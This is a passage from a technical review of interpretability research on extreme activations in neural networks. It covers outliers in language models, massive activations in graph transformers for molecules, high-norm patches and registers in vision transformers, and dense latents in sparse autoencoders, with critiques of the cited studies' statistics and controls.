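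The outlier in *C* may also be a copy of the one in *D*. The transformation *P* starts as the identity, so at the beginning of training *C* is a weighted sum of copies of *D*. The outlier is in dimension 22 in both streams. Unless training changes *P* to remove that dimension, the outlier will appear in *C* whether or not it helps the prediction. Starting *P* as a random rotation would help show whether the outlier is copied, because a copied outlier would then be spread over many coordinates of *C*.

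The result with the stronger penalty is also inconclusive. The paper takes the rise in persistence from 0.58 to 0.96 as a sign that the model relies on the outlier even more. But the penalty discourages additions to *C*, and a stream that rarely changes will have the same leading dimension in most layers anyway. The outlier ratio also fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.3.

The experiments used one run per setting. The 290-million-weight models may also have had too little training, since they predicted worse than the 160-million-weight models, whose perplexity was about 41. The results count against the idea that outliers come only from the stream's two jobs. But the scratch stream still feeds softmax attention through pre-norm, so the other suspected causes were still present.

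### What removal and reappearance can establish

Some researchers consider massive activations by-products, because models have been trained without them and performed just as well. Others think they serve a function, since trained models collapse when the activations are ablated, and outliers have returned after an attempt to design them away. These findings are compatible, because a model can come to depend on massive activations that a differently trained model doesn't need.

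Training a network successfully without an outlier shows that the task doesn't require it. The gated 7-billion-weight model, with a perplexity of 10.1 and a largest activation of 186, shows this for next-word prediction at that scale. LLaMA2-7B may still depend on its massive activations, because its weights developed around them. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates at the input of each ordinary attention layer in six trained hybrid models, average accuracy on downstream tasks fell by between 22% and 64% of its normal level. Training without outliers could also weaken abilities that appear only in larger models or after longer training, and perplexity might not reveal this.

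Retraining a network without massive activations does not show that they are useless in the models that have them, because whatever replaces them may do the same job. Explicit biases, softmax-1 and gates each give an attention head another way to contribute little or a constant. The massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is thus both a constant that the model uses and a by-product of how it was trained.

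*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites a mathematical proof that softmax transformers need attention sinks for certain tasks in which a model must respond only to a particular trigger. However, sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues' models with DynamicTanh had many sinks but no activation above 153.

Training steadily favours an outlier, as its reappearance shows. It returned when McClendon and colleagues erased it, and it moved when Su and colleagues moved the attention layer. But training can favour large values even when they bring no benefit. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the 7-billion-weight model more than tripled, while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.4 and the share of sink heads fell.

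To show that outliers are necessary, researchers would have to prevent them in many different architectures and find that the loss always rises. The gated models are already a counterexample for ordinary language modelling. A standard pre-norm transformer with softmax may still need outliers, though. To test this, researchers would have to limit the activations during training without adding a gate, a bias or a new normalisation, and then compare the loss over several random seeds.

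## What do extreme activations mark in graph networks for molecules?

Extreme activations also occur in networks that predict the properties of molecules. In *Characterizing Massive Activations of Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Sorbi and Marchand-Maillet (2024) treated them mainly as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. In a March 2025 revision, retitled *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, they claimed that the activations encode signals about chemistry.

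### Atoms, bonds and attention

A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as the edges between them. In ZINC, a standard test set of 12,000 molecules, the task is to predict a property called constrained solubility. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports averages of 23.16 atoms and 49.83 edges per molecule, counting each bond once in each direction. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) counts each bond once and reports an average of 24.9 edges.

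A graph transformer uses atoms as tokens. In the design by Dwivedi and Bresson (2020), in *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs*, each atom attends only to its neighbours, and every bond has a vector of its own. The attention score between atoms *i* and *j* depends on both atoms and on the bond between them:

$$s_{ij}=\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\cdot E\,\mathbf{e}_{ij}$$

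Here **q**ᵢ is the query of atom *i*, **k**ⱼ is the key of atom *j*, *d*ₖ is the width of the head, **e**ᵢⱼ is the bond's vector and *E* is a learned matrix. Softmax turns the scores into weights for updating the atoms, and another matrix turns those from all heads into an update for the bond's vector. Because the score multiplies three learned quantities, doubling each makes it eight times as large.

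An extreme score may have little effect on the atoms, because Dwivedi and Bresson limit the terms in the softmax to between −5 and 5. (They describe this limit as coming after the exponential, but a lower bound of −5 would do nothing there, so it probably applies to the scores.) A score of 5,000 then gives the same attention weight as a score of 5, and the excess can affect the prediction only through the bond's vector.

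Bini and colleagues studied this design, called GraphTransformer, and two others, GraphiT and SAN. Besides ZINC, they used TOX21, a set of 7,831 molecules with toxicity labels, and a protein network called OGBN-PROTEINS. The ZINC experiments in *GraphiT* (2021) omitted bond types, so the version of GraphiT with edge features is modified.

### Trained and untrained networks

The researchers divided the magnitude of each edge activation by the median magnitude in its layer:

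$$\text{ratio}(a)=\frac{|a|}{\text{median}(|\text{edge activations}|)}$$

They then took the largest ratio in each small batch of inputs and compared it with the range for an untrained network of the same design. Most trained networks exceeded this range, and many passed the threshold of 1,000 used for language models. GraphTransformer often exceeded 10,000 on ZINC. The comparison with untrained networks is good evidence that the extreme ratios arise during training. However, a ratio can also rise because the median falls. For example, a largest activation of 5 with a median of 0.005 gives a ratio of 1,000, but it would not meet the original criterion for massive activations, which also requires a magnitude above 100.

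In the affected layers, almost every edge had at least one massive activation. LLaMA2-7B has them at only one or two tokens, so the massive activations in graph networks may be more like outlier dimensions. Bini and colleagues suggest that the network spreads them out because attention reaches only neighbouring atoms.

To describe the whole distribution, they took the negative logarithm of each ratio, which puts a ratio of 1,000 at −3, on the far left. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with one long tail, and used the KS statistic to measure the gap between the curve and the data.

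| Layer | What the histogram shows | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No separate group of extreme ratios | 0.020 |
| Trained | A large hump of extreme ratios | 0.168 |
| Trained | A spike at a ratio of about 1,000 | 0.027 |
| Trained | A smaller hump of extreme ratios | 0.019 |

Bini and colleagues interpret a higher KS statistic as evidence of massive activations. The last layer is a counterexample, because it has visible outliers but a slightly lower statistic (0.019) than the untrained layer (0.020). Any threshold low enough to flag the last layer would also flag the untrained one. They call the untrained layer's fit very good and still conclude that the last layer has massive activations, so they must have relied on the histogram.

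The KS statistic does not measure how far away a few values lie, and the fitting method makes it even less sensitive to outliers. By definition, half of the ratios are above 1, so their negative logarithms are below zero. Because an ordinary gamma distribution covers only positive numbers, the researchers must have shifted the curve. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which never leaves an observation outside the curve's range, so the curve has to extend to the most extreme activation.

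A KS statistic of 0.020 does not show that the untrained layer follows a gamma distribution. With more than about 5,100 independent activations, the standard test would reject all four fits, and the correct threshold is even lower because the researchers fitted the curve to the same data. The large hump with a KS statistic of 0.168 clearly changes the distribution. For the other layers, the histograms and the comparison with untrained ratios are better evidence than the KS statistic.

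### Common and rare bonds

In the revised paper, Bini and colleagues find that massive activations in ZINC occur mostly on single and double bonds, and not on triple bonds, which make up 0.26% of edges. They regard triple bonds as chemically more informative and conclude that massive activations mark the less informative edges.

With 24.9 bonds per molecule, that percentage amounts to about 65 triple bonds in the 1,000 test molecules. Whether their lack of massive activations is surprising depends on how many bonds the researchers flag. If they flagged 1% of the test bonds at random, they would expect 0.65 triple bonds among the 249 flagged, and would find none in about half of all cases. If they flagged 5%, they would expect 3.2 and would find none in about 4% of cases. (These figures treat bonds as independent, although bonds in the same molecule are not.)

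A fair comparison therefore has to account for how common each type is. Tori, Bini and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology*, a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, use such a correction to study where in a graph the massive activations occur. For bond types, the same measure would be

$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{share of massively activated edges that have this type}}{\text{share of all edges that have this type}}$$

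An enrichment of 1 means that a bond type has exactly as many massive activations as its frequency predicts. Single bonds could account for most of the massive activations and still have an enrichment below 1.

If almost every other bond has a massive activation, chance can't explain why 65 triple bonds lack one, but the rarity of triple bonds could. The 10,000 training molecules contain only about 650 of them, so the network had few examples from which to learn a large response. The vocabulary items that didn't trigger massive activations in LLaMA2-7B were also mostly rare, and their lack of massive activations doesn't imply that they are especially informative.

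"Informative" can also mean two things. In information theory, a rare event is informative because it is surprising, so saying that massive activations tend not to occur on informative bonds would only restate that they tend not to occur on rare ones. The chemical claim is that triple bonds are more useful for predicting solubility. One could test this by replacing each bond's type with another and measuring how much the prediction error rises per bond.

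### The dummy node

Bini and colleagues also retrained the network after adding a dummy node to each molecule and connecting it to the atoms. The massive activations moved to the dummy node's edges, which represent no chemical bond. The researchers take this as confirmation that massive activations move to the least informative edges.

The experiment changes the input and trains a new network, although the paper calls it an ablation and no unit is removed. It can therefore show where massive activations form, but not whether a trained network needs them.

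The dummy edges are also very common. If the dummy node connects to every atom, an average molecule has 23.2 dummy edges and 24.9 bonds, so dummy edges make up 48% of all edges. They would be the most common type unless more than 93% of the bonds were single. One benzene ring is enough to bring an average-sized molecule below that level, because the ring's three double bonds are 12% of the molecule's bonds. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of low information from that of high frequency.

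The dummy node is also a hub, with about 23 neighbours compared with an average of 2.1 for an atom. When attention is restricted to neighbours, an atom with two neighbours can receive a total attention of at most 2 per head from them. The dummy node can receive up to about 23, and it is the only node that every atom can attend to, which makes it a convenient attention sink.

Independent work on sinks makes this explanation more plausible. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, studied GRIT, a graph transformer that rarely forms sinks on molecules. When he replaced its gated attention score with a dot product between queries and keys, the sink rate on the same graphs rose from 0.09 to 0.68. He concludes that sinks form when attention uses a dot-product score and can concentrate on a distinguishable node. GraphTransformer's score contains a dot product,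 and a dummy node connected to every atom is easy to distinguish. The support is only indirect, however, because Bismuth measured attention to nodes, while Bini and colleagues measured activations on edges.

Other dummy structures could separate the three explanations.

| Change to each molecule | Chemically meaningless? | Common? | Hub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dummy node connected to every atom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
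| A separate dummy node for each atom | Yes | Yes | No |
| One dummy node connected to one random atom | Yes | No | No |
| A new label on 0.26% of bonds, chosen at random | Yes | No | No |

If massive activations occur on meaningless edges, they should appear in all four cases. If they depend on how common an edge type is, they should appear only in the first two, and if they depend on a hub, only in the first. The random labels are the closest comparison with triple bonds, because they are equally rare but carry no chemical information.

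The dummy edges may not remain uninformative inside the network. After one layer, the dummy node can combine information from all the atoms, and in the next layer it can pass this on to each of them. Bini and colleagues mention that some graph transformers add a global node with the same connections to capture information about the whole graph.

### Where the values are and what they encode

If massive activations did occur more often on uninformative edges, an observer could learn something about an edge from their location, but their exact sizes might still be nearly constant, as they are at the first token in LLaMA2-13B.

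Even the location of a massive activation would give little information. If massive activations occurred on every bond except triple bonds, checking a bond for a massive activation would give an average of 0.026 bits about whether the bond is triple, which the observer could read directly from the input. On a dummy edge, a massive activation would show only that the edge is a dummy, which the researchers knew because they had added it.

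To show that the values themselves carry chemical information, researchers would have to compare edges of the same type. They could, for example, test whether the exact size of the activation predicts ring membership among single bonds with massive activations. As for any probe, they would need a shuffled-label control and separate test molecules. The revised paper also describes massive activations as "overwriting" domain signals, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that they encode such signals.

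### Explicit biases

Bini and colleagues also tested whether massive activations act as biases, using a method similar to the learned keys and values that removed them from GPT-2. They added two terms to the attention outputs, *b*ₑ for edges and *b*ᵥ for nodes:

$$b_e=Qke',\qquad b_v=\mathrm{softmax}(A_e)\,v'$$

*Q* holds the queries and *A*ₑ is the edge attention output, while *k*, *e*′ and *v*′ are learned vectors that belong to no particular atom or bond. The researchers also added biases to the linear layers before attention. After training, the activation ratios were much closer to those of untrained networks. Each table entry gives the test loss of the standard network, followed by the loss with explicit biases.

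| Network | ZINC | TOX21 | OGBN-PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTransformer | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| GraphiT | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.16 |
| SAN | 0.18 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The researchers describe the test loss as "relatively unchanged". This is fair for OGBN-PROTEINS but not for ZINC, where all three networks got worse. GraphiT's loss more than doubled, and SAN's rose by half. On TOX21, two networks improved by about a sixth.

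The ZINC losses don't fit the pattern in GPT-2, where explicit biases replaced massive activations without hurting performance. The massive activations may have done something that the biases couldn't, or the biases may have made training harder. The table gives one loss per setting without a measure of spread, so random variation between runs might also explain some of the differences. These results don't show that the massive activations encoded chemistry, since removing a constant that the network uses can also raise the loss.

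The first version of the paper also tested whether massive activations make a network easier to attack. The researchers added noise to the inputs of GraphTransformer on TOX21 and optimised the noise to raise the loss. At a noise level of 0.10, the loss was 4.73% higher with optimised noise than with random noise in the standard network, and 2.53% higher in the network with explicit biases. At 0.01, the differences were 1.50% and 1.41%. But the network with biases starts from a higher loss. If random noise at 0.01 hardly changes the loss, the attack adds about 0.0038 to the standard network's loss and 0.0041 to the other's, so it raises the loss slightly more in the network with biases. Only the result at the highest noise level clearly favours the explicit biases.

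### Later studies

Bini and colleagues published the revised study at an ICLR workshop in 2025, then under the same title at the EXPLIMED workshop that October. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the bond-type or dummy-node result.

The follow-up by Tori and colleagues flags edges above the 95th percentile of activation ratios instead of those above 1,000. This rule selects about 5% of edges in any network, even an untrained one, so it can show where the largest values are but not whether they are abnormal. They also describe these values as attention weights, which can't exceed 1 after softmax. Some ratios on Tox21 are between 100 and 1,000, which would require half of the weights to be below 0.01, so Tori and colleagues may have recorded the scores before softmax.

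A small graph transformer was trained on artificial graphs made of two groups of four nodes, with every node connected to the others in its group and a single bridge between the groups. The transformer had to carry a random signal from a node in one group to a node in the other. Some graphs also contained dummy groups, with constant signals and their own bridges to the target group.

In the layer where the signal crosses the bridge, the useful bridge had clearly higher activation ratios than the dummy bridges in three of four settings. In the fourth, typical ratios were similar, but the ratios varied more on the useful bridge. Tori and colleagues infer that the activations depend on the content of the signal. This is the most direct evidence in either study that the values carry information. However, the dummy signals never changed, so activations on their bridges would probably be stable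 even if the network did not distinguish relevant signals from irrelevant ones. Repeating the experiment with dummy signals that vary as much as the real one would test this.

The highest ratios occurred on edges within the groups, which Tori and colleagues suggest may serve as attention sinks. But 10 of the 13 edges in the basic graph are within groups, so if all edges behaved alike, the largest value would fall on one of these 77% of the time.

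Another experiment conflicts with the idea that massive activations mark unimportant edges. Tori and colleagues deleted edges from graphs of peptides (short chains of amino acids) and measured the increase in validation loss. They distinguished bottlenecks (edges that connect otherwise poorly connected parts of a graph) from other edges.

| Deleted edges | Added loss, predicting function | Added loss, predicting structure |
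|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks with massive activations | 0.112 | 0.133 |
| Bottlenecks without massive activations | 0.051 | 0.079 |
| Other edges with massive activations | 0.015 | 0.030 |

Among bottleneck edges, deleting those with massive activations did more damage than deleting those without. This suggests the edges with massive activations matter more, although a fair comparison would need equal numbers of edges in each group. Deleting an edge removes the whole connection, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the activation. Tori and colleagues summarise the earlier study as showing that massive activations indicate *informative* edges, but Bini and colleagues had concluded the opposite.

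Extreme activations also appear in graph language models, which feed a graph into a language model as a series of tokens. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) found that the graph tokens with extreme activations don't reliably receive the most attention. In one such model, LLaGA, the tokens with the largest activations were often padding, which doesn't represent any node.

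## Are high-norm patches in vision transformers artefacts?

The graph studies did not establish whether extreme activations encode anything about the input. The evidence from vision transformers is better because several teams have probed and edited the same released models. These models produce much longer vectors for a few patches of an image than for the rest. One team concluded that these patches store information about the whole image, while another concluded that their extreme values are constants unrelated to the image.

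### Bright spots in the background

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. With 14 × 14 pixel patches, a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a grid of 256 patches. The model turns each patch's pixels into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. Most models also add a class token, which has no pixels but gathers information from the patches through attention. Classifiers usually compute their prediction from this token.

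An attention map shows how much the class token attends to each patch. In many models, a few patches of sky or bare wall get by far the most attention, although one would expect the main object to get it. The vectors for these patches are often unusually long too, so researchers call them high-norm patches.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied high-norm patches mainly in DINOv2, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch vectors had a norm, or length, between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers began to separate from the other patches around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. They mostly occurred where a patch looked like its four neighbours.

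Part of the pattern did come from a flaw in the code. In the official DINOv2 model, outliers were more common in certain columns of the grid, which produced vertical stripes. The researchers traced the stripes to a step that shrank the table of position vectors without smoothing it. Adding smoothing removed the stripes but not the outliers.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the study on more models and found outliers in several small ones, so size alone doesn't determine whether they appear. They also found patches in DINOv2-L that receive a lot of attention but have ordinary norms. This mismatch may arise because they measured norms at the output of the last block, whereas the attention map depends on that block's input. Sun and colleagues found that DINOv2-L's extreme values are present in late layers but absent from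 the final output.

### What the patches contain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches from the largest DINOv2 model. Two probes tested for local information by predicting the patch's position and its pixels. They trained others to classify the whole image from one randomly chosen patch.

| Probe | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, exactly right | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
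| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Types of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Types of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The pixels in a patch of empty sky can't identify an aircraft's type, so that information must have come from other patches. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model recognises patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

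The replication supports the claim about global information in ordinary vision transformers. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy of 68.3% for high-norm patches and 50.0% for normal ones in the largest DINOv2 model, and 69.5% and 59.2% in OpenCLIP-B, which learned to match images with captions. The loss of position information is less general. In DINOv2, accuracy at predicting position was 45.5% for normal patches and 7.6% for high-norm ones, but in OpenCLIP-B it was slightly higher for high-norm patches (8.2%) than for normal ones (6.8%).

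Their definition of an outlier, the longest 2% of vectors in each model, complicates comparisons between models because it selects some patches even if none is abnormal. In PVT-b2, a model that reduces the resolution in stages, the probe located high-norm patches with 100% accuracy. If the longest vectors always occur in the same place, a probe could achieve this without using any information in the vectors.

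Darcet and colleagues called the patches artefacts because of the trouble they cause, even though they contain global information. The patches spoil attention maps and lose the local detail that tasks such as segmentation need. They also disrupt LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches. On a standard set of photographs, LOST located an object correctly in 35.3% of images with DINOv2 and 61.9% with the older DINO, which has no such outliers. However, the network produces these patches through its learned weights, so they aren't numerical artefacts. The FP16 overflow in DINOv2-L is a separate problem.

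### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that start from learned values and contain no pixels. The model uses them during its computation, and the researchers discard them at the end. Patches in these models no longer had unusually high norms. In a DINOv2 model trained for the comparison, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

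Both the high norms and the global information had moved to the registers. In a model without registers, a probe on a high-norm patch identified aircraft types with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. A probe on a normal patch reached about 15% in both models.

Registers did not help LOST in OpenCLIP, where its success rate fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used the values from that model's attention layers. Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers in the queries and keys but not in the values, which is consistent with an attention sink.

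### A constant instead of a memory

Sun and colleagues looked at single coordinates instead of the whole vector's length. In CLIP and DINOv2 models, they found fewer than four massive activations per image. These occurred in fixed dimensions but at different patches, and their sizes were similar across 1,000 images. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero lowered accuracy considerably, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

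The largest DINOv2 model with registers has massive activations in only one of its four registers, which also receives most of the class token's attention. To test whether registers need to store information about the image, Sun and colleagues replaced all four at the output of every layer with their averages over 10,000 images.

| ImageNet accuracy | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
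| Original registers | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Average registers | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

They conclude that registers act as learned biases, and offer this as an alternative to the view that registers act as memory. The experiment is strong evidence that these models don't need image-specific registers to classify ImageNet images. But it can't show that the registers contain no information about the image, because the class token may hold the same information. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to a classifier that already used the class token and the average patch, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points.

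### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a few neurons, meaning entries of the intermediate vector in a feed-forward block. They averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier patches of many images and selected those with the highest averages. Ten neurons were enough for OpenCLIP-B and 45 for DINOv2-L.

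To move an outlier, they copied each selected neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had the high norm and received the attention. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

Two controls tested whether the choice of neurons matters. In the first, the researchers moved the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers. In the second, they gave the random neurons the high activations of the register neurons. Neither control produced an outlier at the chosen patch, so a high activation alone is not enough to create one.

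The effect also depends on a neuron's output weights, which determine what it adds to the token. Register neurons in OpenCLIP have large output weights in a few dimensions, such as 408 and 579, and the random neurons do not. The second control matched the activations but not the size of these weights, so it doesn't show whether their size or their direction matters more. Direction probably plays a part, because moving the activations of neurons in layer 5 or earlier also changed the activations in layer 6, where the outliers emerge. The early neurons may turn the token towards a direction that a later block amplifies, as happens in LLaMA2-7B.

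Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers to an extra token, called a test-time register, that started as all zeros. This cleaned up the attention maps without retraining. The table compares three versions of DINOv2-L.

| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation score (higher is better) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
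| Depth estimation error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Images where LOST finds an object | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The model with trained registers came from a separate training run, so small differences from it may be random. The gain in object discovery is far too large to be random, but OpenCLIP again barely improved, from 30.8% to 30.9%.

Moving outliers also gave causal evidence that they erase local information. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced the success rate of such attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, and covering the text in the image reduced it to 7.6%.

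Jiang and colleagues' results on global information support both sides. A probe on DINOv2-L's test-time register classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original outliers, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre. Since the register started as zeros, this information must have reached it through attention. Probing an extra token without the high activations would show whether those activations are involved.

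However, the network may not need that information. Switching off the register neurons in OpenCLIP-B lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, averaged from the test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer. For ImageNet classification, OpenCLIP-B therefore needs something constant to attend to, but not stored information about the image. The probe and the replacement used different models, though, so the same replacement in DINOv2 would be a better test.

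### How both readings can be true

The two readings could both be true of the same token, because its few massive coordinates could be constant while its other coordinates describe the image.

Suppose a patch vector has 1,024 coordinates. Two are 300 and −150, and the other 1,022, which carry the information, have magnitudes of about 1. The vector's length is then about 337, compared with 32 for an ordinary patch. Normalisation divides every coordinate by about 10.5, which shrinks the informative ones to about 0.095. A probe trained only on such patches can compensate with weights ten times larger, but the network's own blocks can't, because they apply the same weights to every token. A probe may therefore find information that the network hardly uses.

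This calculation doesn't rule out that the network uses the information. An attention head that gives the outlier ten times as much attention as an ordinary patch receives the small coordinates at about full strength.

An experiment could test the massive coordinates separately from the rest of the vector. First, researchers would replace only the massive coordinates with their averages. If the probe still works, the information is in the other coordinates. Next, they would keep the massive coordinates and take the rest from an outlier in another image. If the model's output moves towards its output for the other image, the network uses that information. They would have to repeat the swap in every layer after the outliers appear, since attention could otherwise restore the original content. As a control, they would make the same swap between normal patches. The tests should include segmentation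 and depth estimation as well as classification.

### Replacement experiments in 2026

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with the two parts separated. The closest is *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026), which replaced whole registers in DINOv2 and DINOv3 with zeros, averages, matched noise or the registers of other images. Zeros made the attention patterns diverge increasingly from layer to layer, while averages preserved them, so zeroing makes the models seem more dependent on the registers' content than they are. But replacing a whole register can't show which coordinates contain the information that probes find, and the experiment didn't cover high-norm patches.

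Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, show that registers contain information about the image. They used a linear probe to predict an image's average colour from all of DINOv2's patches. Adding the registers raised the share of variance the probe explained from 57% to 66%. Adding shuffled registers or random noise did not help on average.

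Drexlin and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct images from patches and registers. When they then kept an image's patches but replaced its registers with those from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards that of the copy. The registers therefore affect a decoder trained to use them, but this doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses the colour information. They also trained a network to predict the registers from the patches. The predicted registers gave better reconstructions than average or shuffled registers, so the patches must contain some of the same information.

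*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) argues that only registers carry high-level content and that high-norm patches store texture and structure. As evidence, it uses a vision-language model to label each unit of a sparse autoencoder by describing the patches that activate that unit most. This method is biased towards texture because high-norm patches mostly lie in plain backgrounds. A description of their pixels will mention texture even if their vectors encode something else, such as the type of aircraft in the image.

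*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) describes massive activations as the main carriers of semantic information in diffusion transformers that generate images. But it uses the term for whole channels that account for most of the total magnitude. These are closer to outlier dimensions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that single extreme values in CLIP and DINOv2 are nearly constant.

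In some models, high norms and information about the image may occur in different tokens. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed each register separately in a diffusion transformer that works directly on an image's pixels. The registers with the highest norms had the lowest accuracy, about 2%, while some of the others reached about 90%. In DINOv2-L, by contrast, the high-norm token scored 84.5%. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, researchers could probe the register with the massive activations separately from the other three to see whether it also holds information about the image.

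## Are frequently active units in sparse autoencoders real features?

The tests on vision transformers probed and edited a network's activations directly. Many researchers first use a second network, a sparse autoencoder like the one for the birdsong model Bird-MAE, to translate the activations into a longer list of numbers. Most of the autoencoder's units are active on fewer than one token in a hundred, but a few are active on a tenth or even half of all tokens. These units are anomalous because they are active so often, and their values need not be large. The autoencoder may also have created them itself, a possibility that doesn't arise with massive activations.

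### What a sparse autoencoder does

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few of these directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$\mathbf{z}=f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

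Here **x** is an activation vector from the network under study and **x̂** is its reconstruction. Each entry of **z** is a latent, and the matching column of *W*_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The function *f* is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

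The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, scaled by λ, so every active latent adds to the loss. Newer versions control the number of active latents instead. TopK autoencoders keep only the *k* largest latents for each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents, and in one setting about 160 were active per token. The average density was therefore about 0.2%, and a latent with a density of 10% would be active about 46 times as often as average.

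A frequently active latent looks suspicious because a specific concept should be rare. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists a latent that was automatically labelled as being about climate change but is active on more than 96% of tokens, so the label must be wrong or badly incomplete. But a frequently active latent can still be informative. Whether a latent is active carries at most 0.02 bits per token if it is active on 0.2% of tokens, 0.24 bits if it is active on 96%, and 1 bit if it is active on 50%.

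### A loss function that tolerates dense latents

The training loss gives one reason to suspect the tool. A penalty on the number of active latents depends only on their average density, as Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) point out in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. One latent that is active on 40% of tokens costs as much as forty latents that are each active on 1%. The researchers therefore added a term that grows with the square of the density *p*ᵢ:

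$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

With *p*₀ = 0.1, the penalty is now 2.0λ for the single latent that is active 40% of the time, and 0.44λ in total for the forty latents that are each active 1% of the time. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this change removed most of the dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

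The number of dense latents thus depends on the loss, but this doesn't make them artefacts, because the network's activations were the same under both losses. In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a signal that is present most of the time. Splitting them into rarer latents would then describe the network less accurately, even if the new latents were easier to label.

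### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the activations contain such a signal. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25, the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and selected all latents with a density above 10%. Together, the directions of these latents span a subspace. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace, one can remove it from every activation vector:

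$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-QQ^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

They then trained a new autoencoder on the altered activations. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third autoencoder. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. The result held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

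If the training procedure produced dense latents from any data, it would have produced them again from the altered activations, because the researchers changed only the data. Dense latents therefore require something in the removed subspace. The control shows that removing an arbitrary subspace of the same dimension isn't enough to prevent them.

The control matched the number of latents but apparently not how much of the activations they account for. If two latents have similar values when active, one with a density of 40% contributes a hundred times as much to the total squared activation as one with a density of 0.4%. Removing the dense subspace may therefore have changed the activations far more than the control did. A stricter control would remove a subspace with the same dimension and variance but few dense directions.

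### Antipodal pairs

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Since a latent can't be negative, an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be either above or below its usual level. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent *i* a score:

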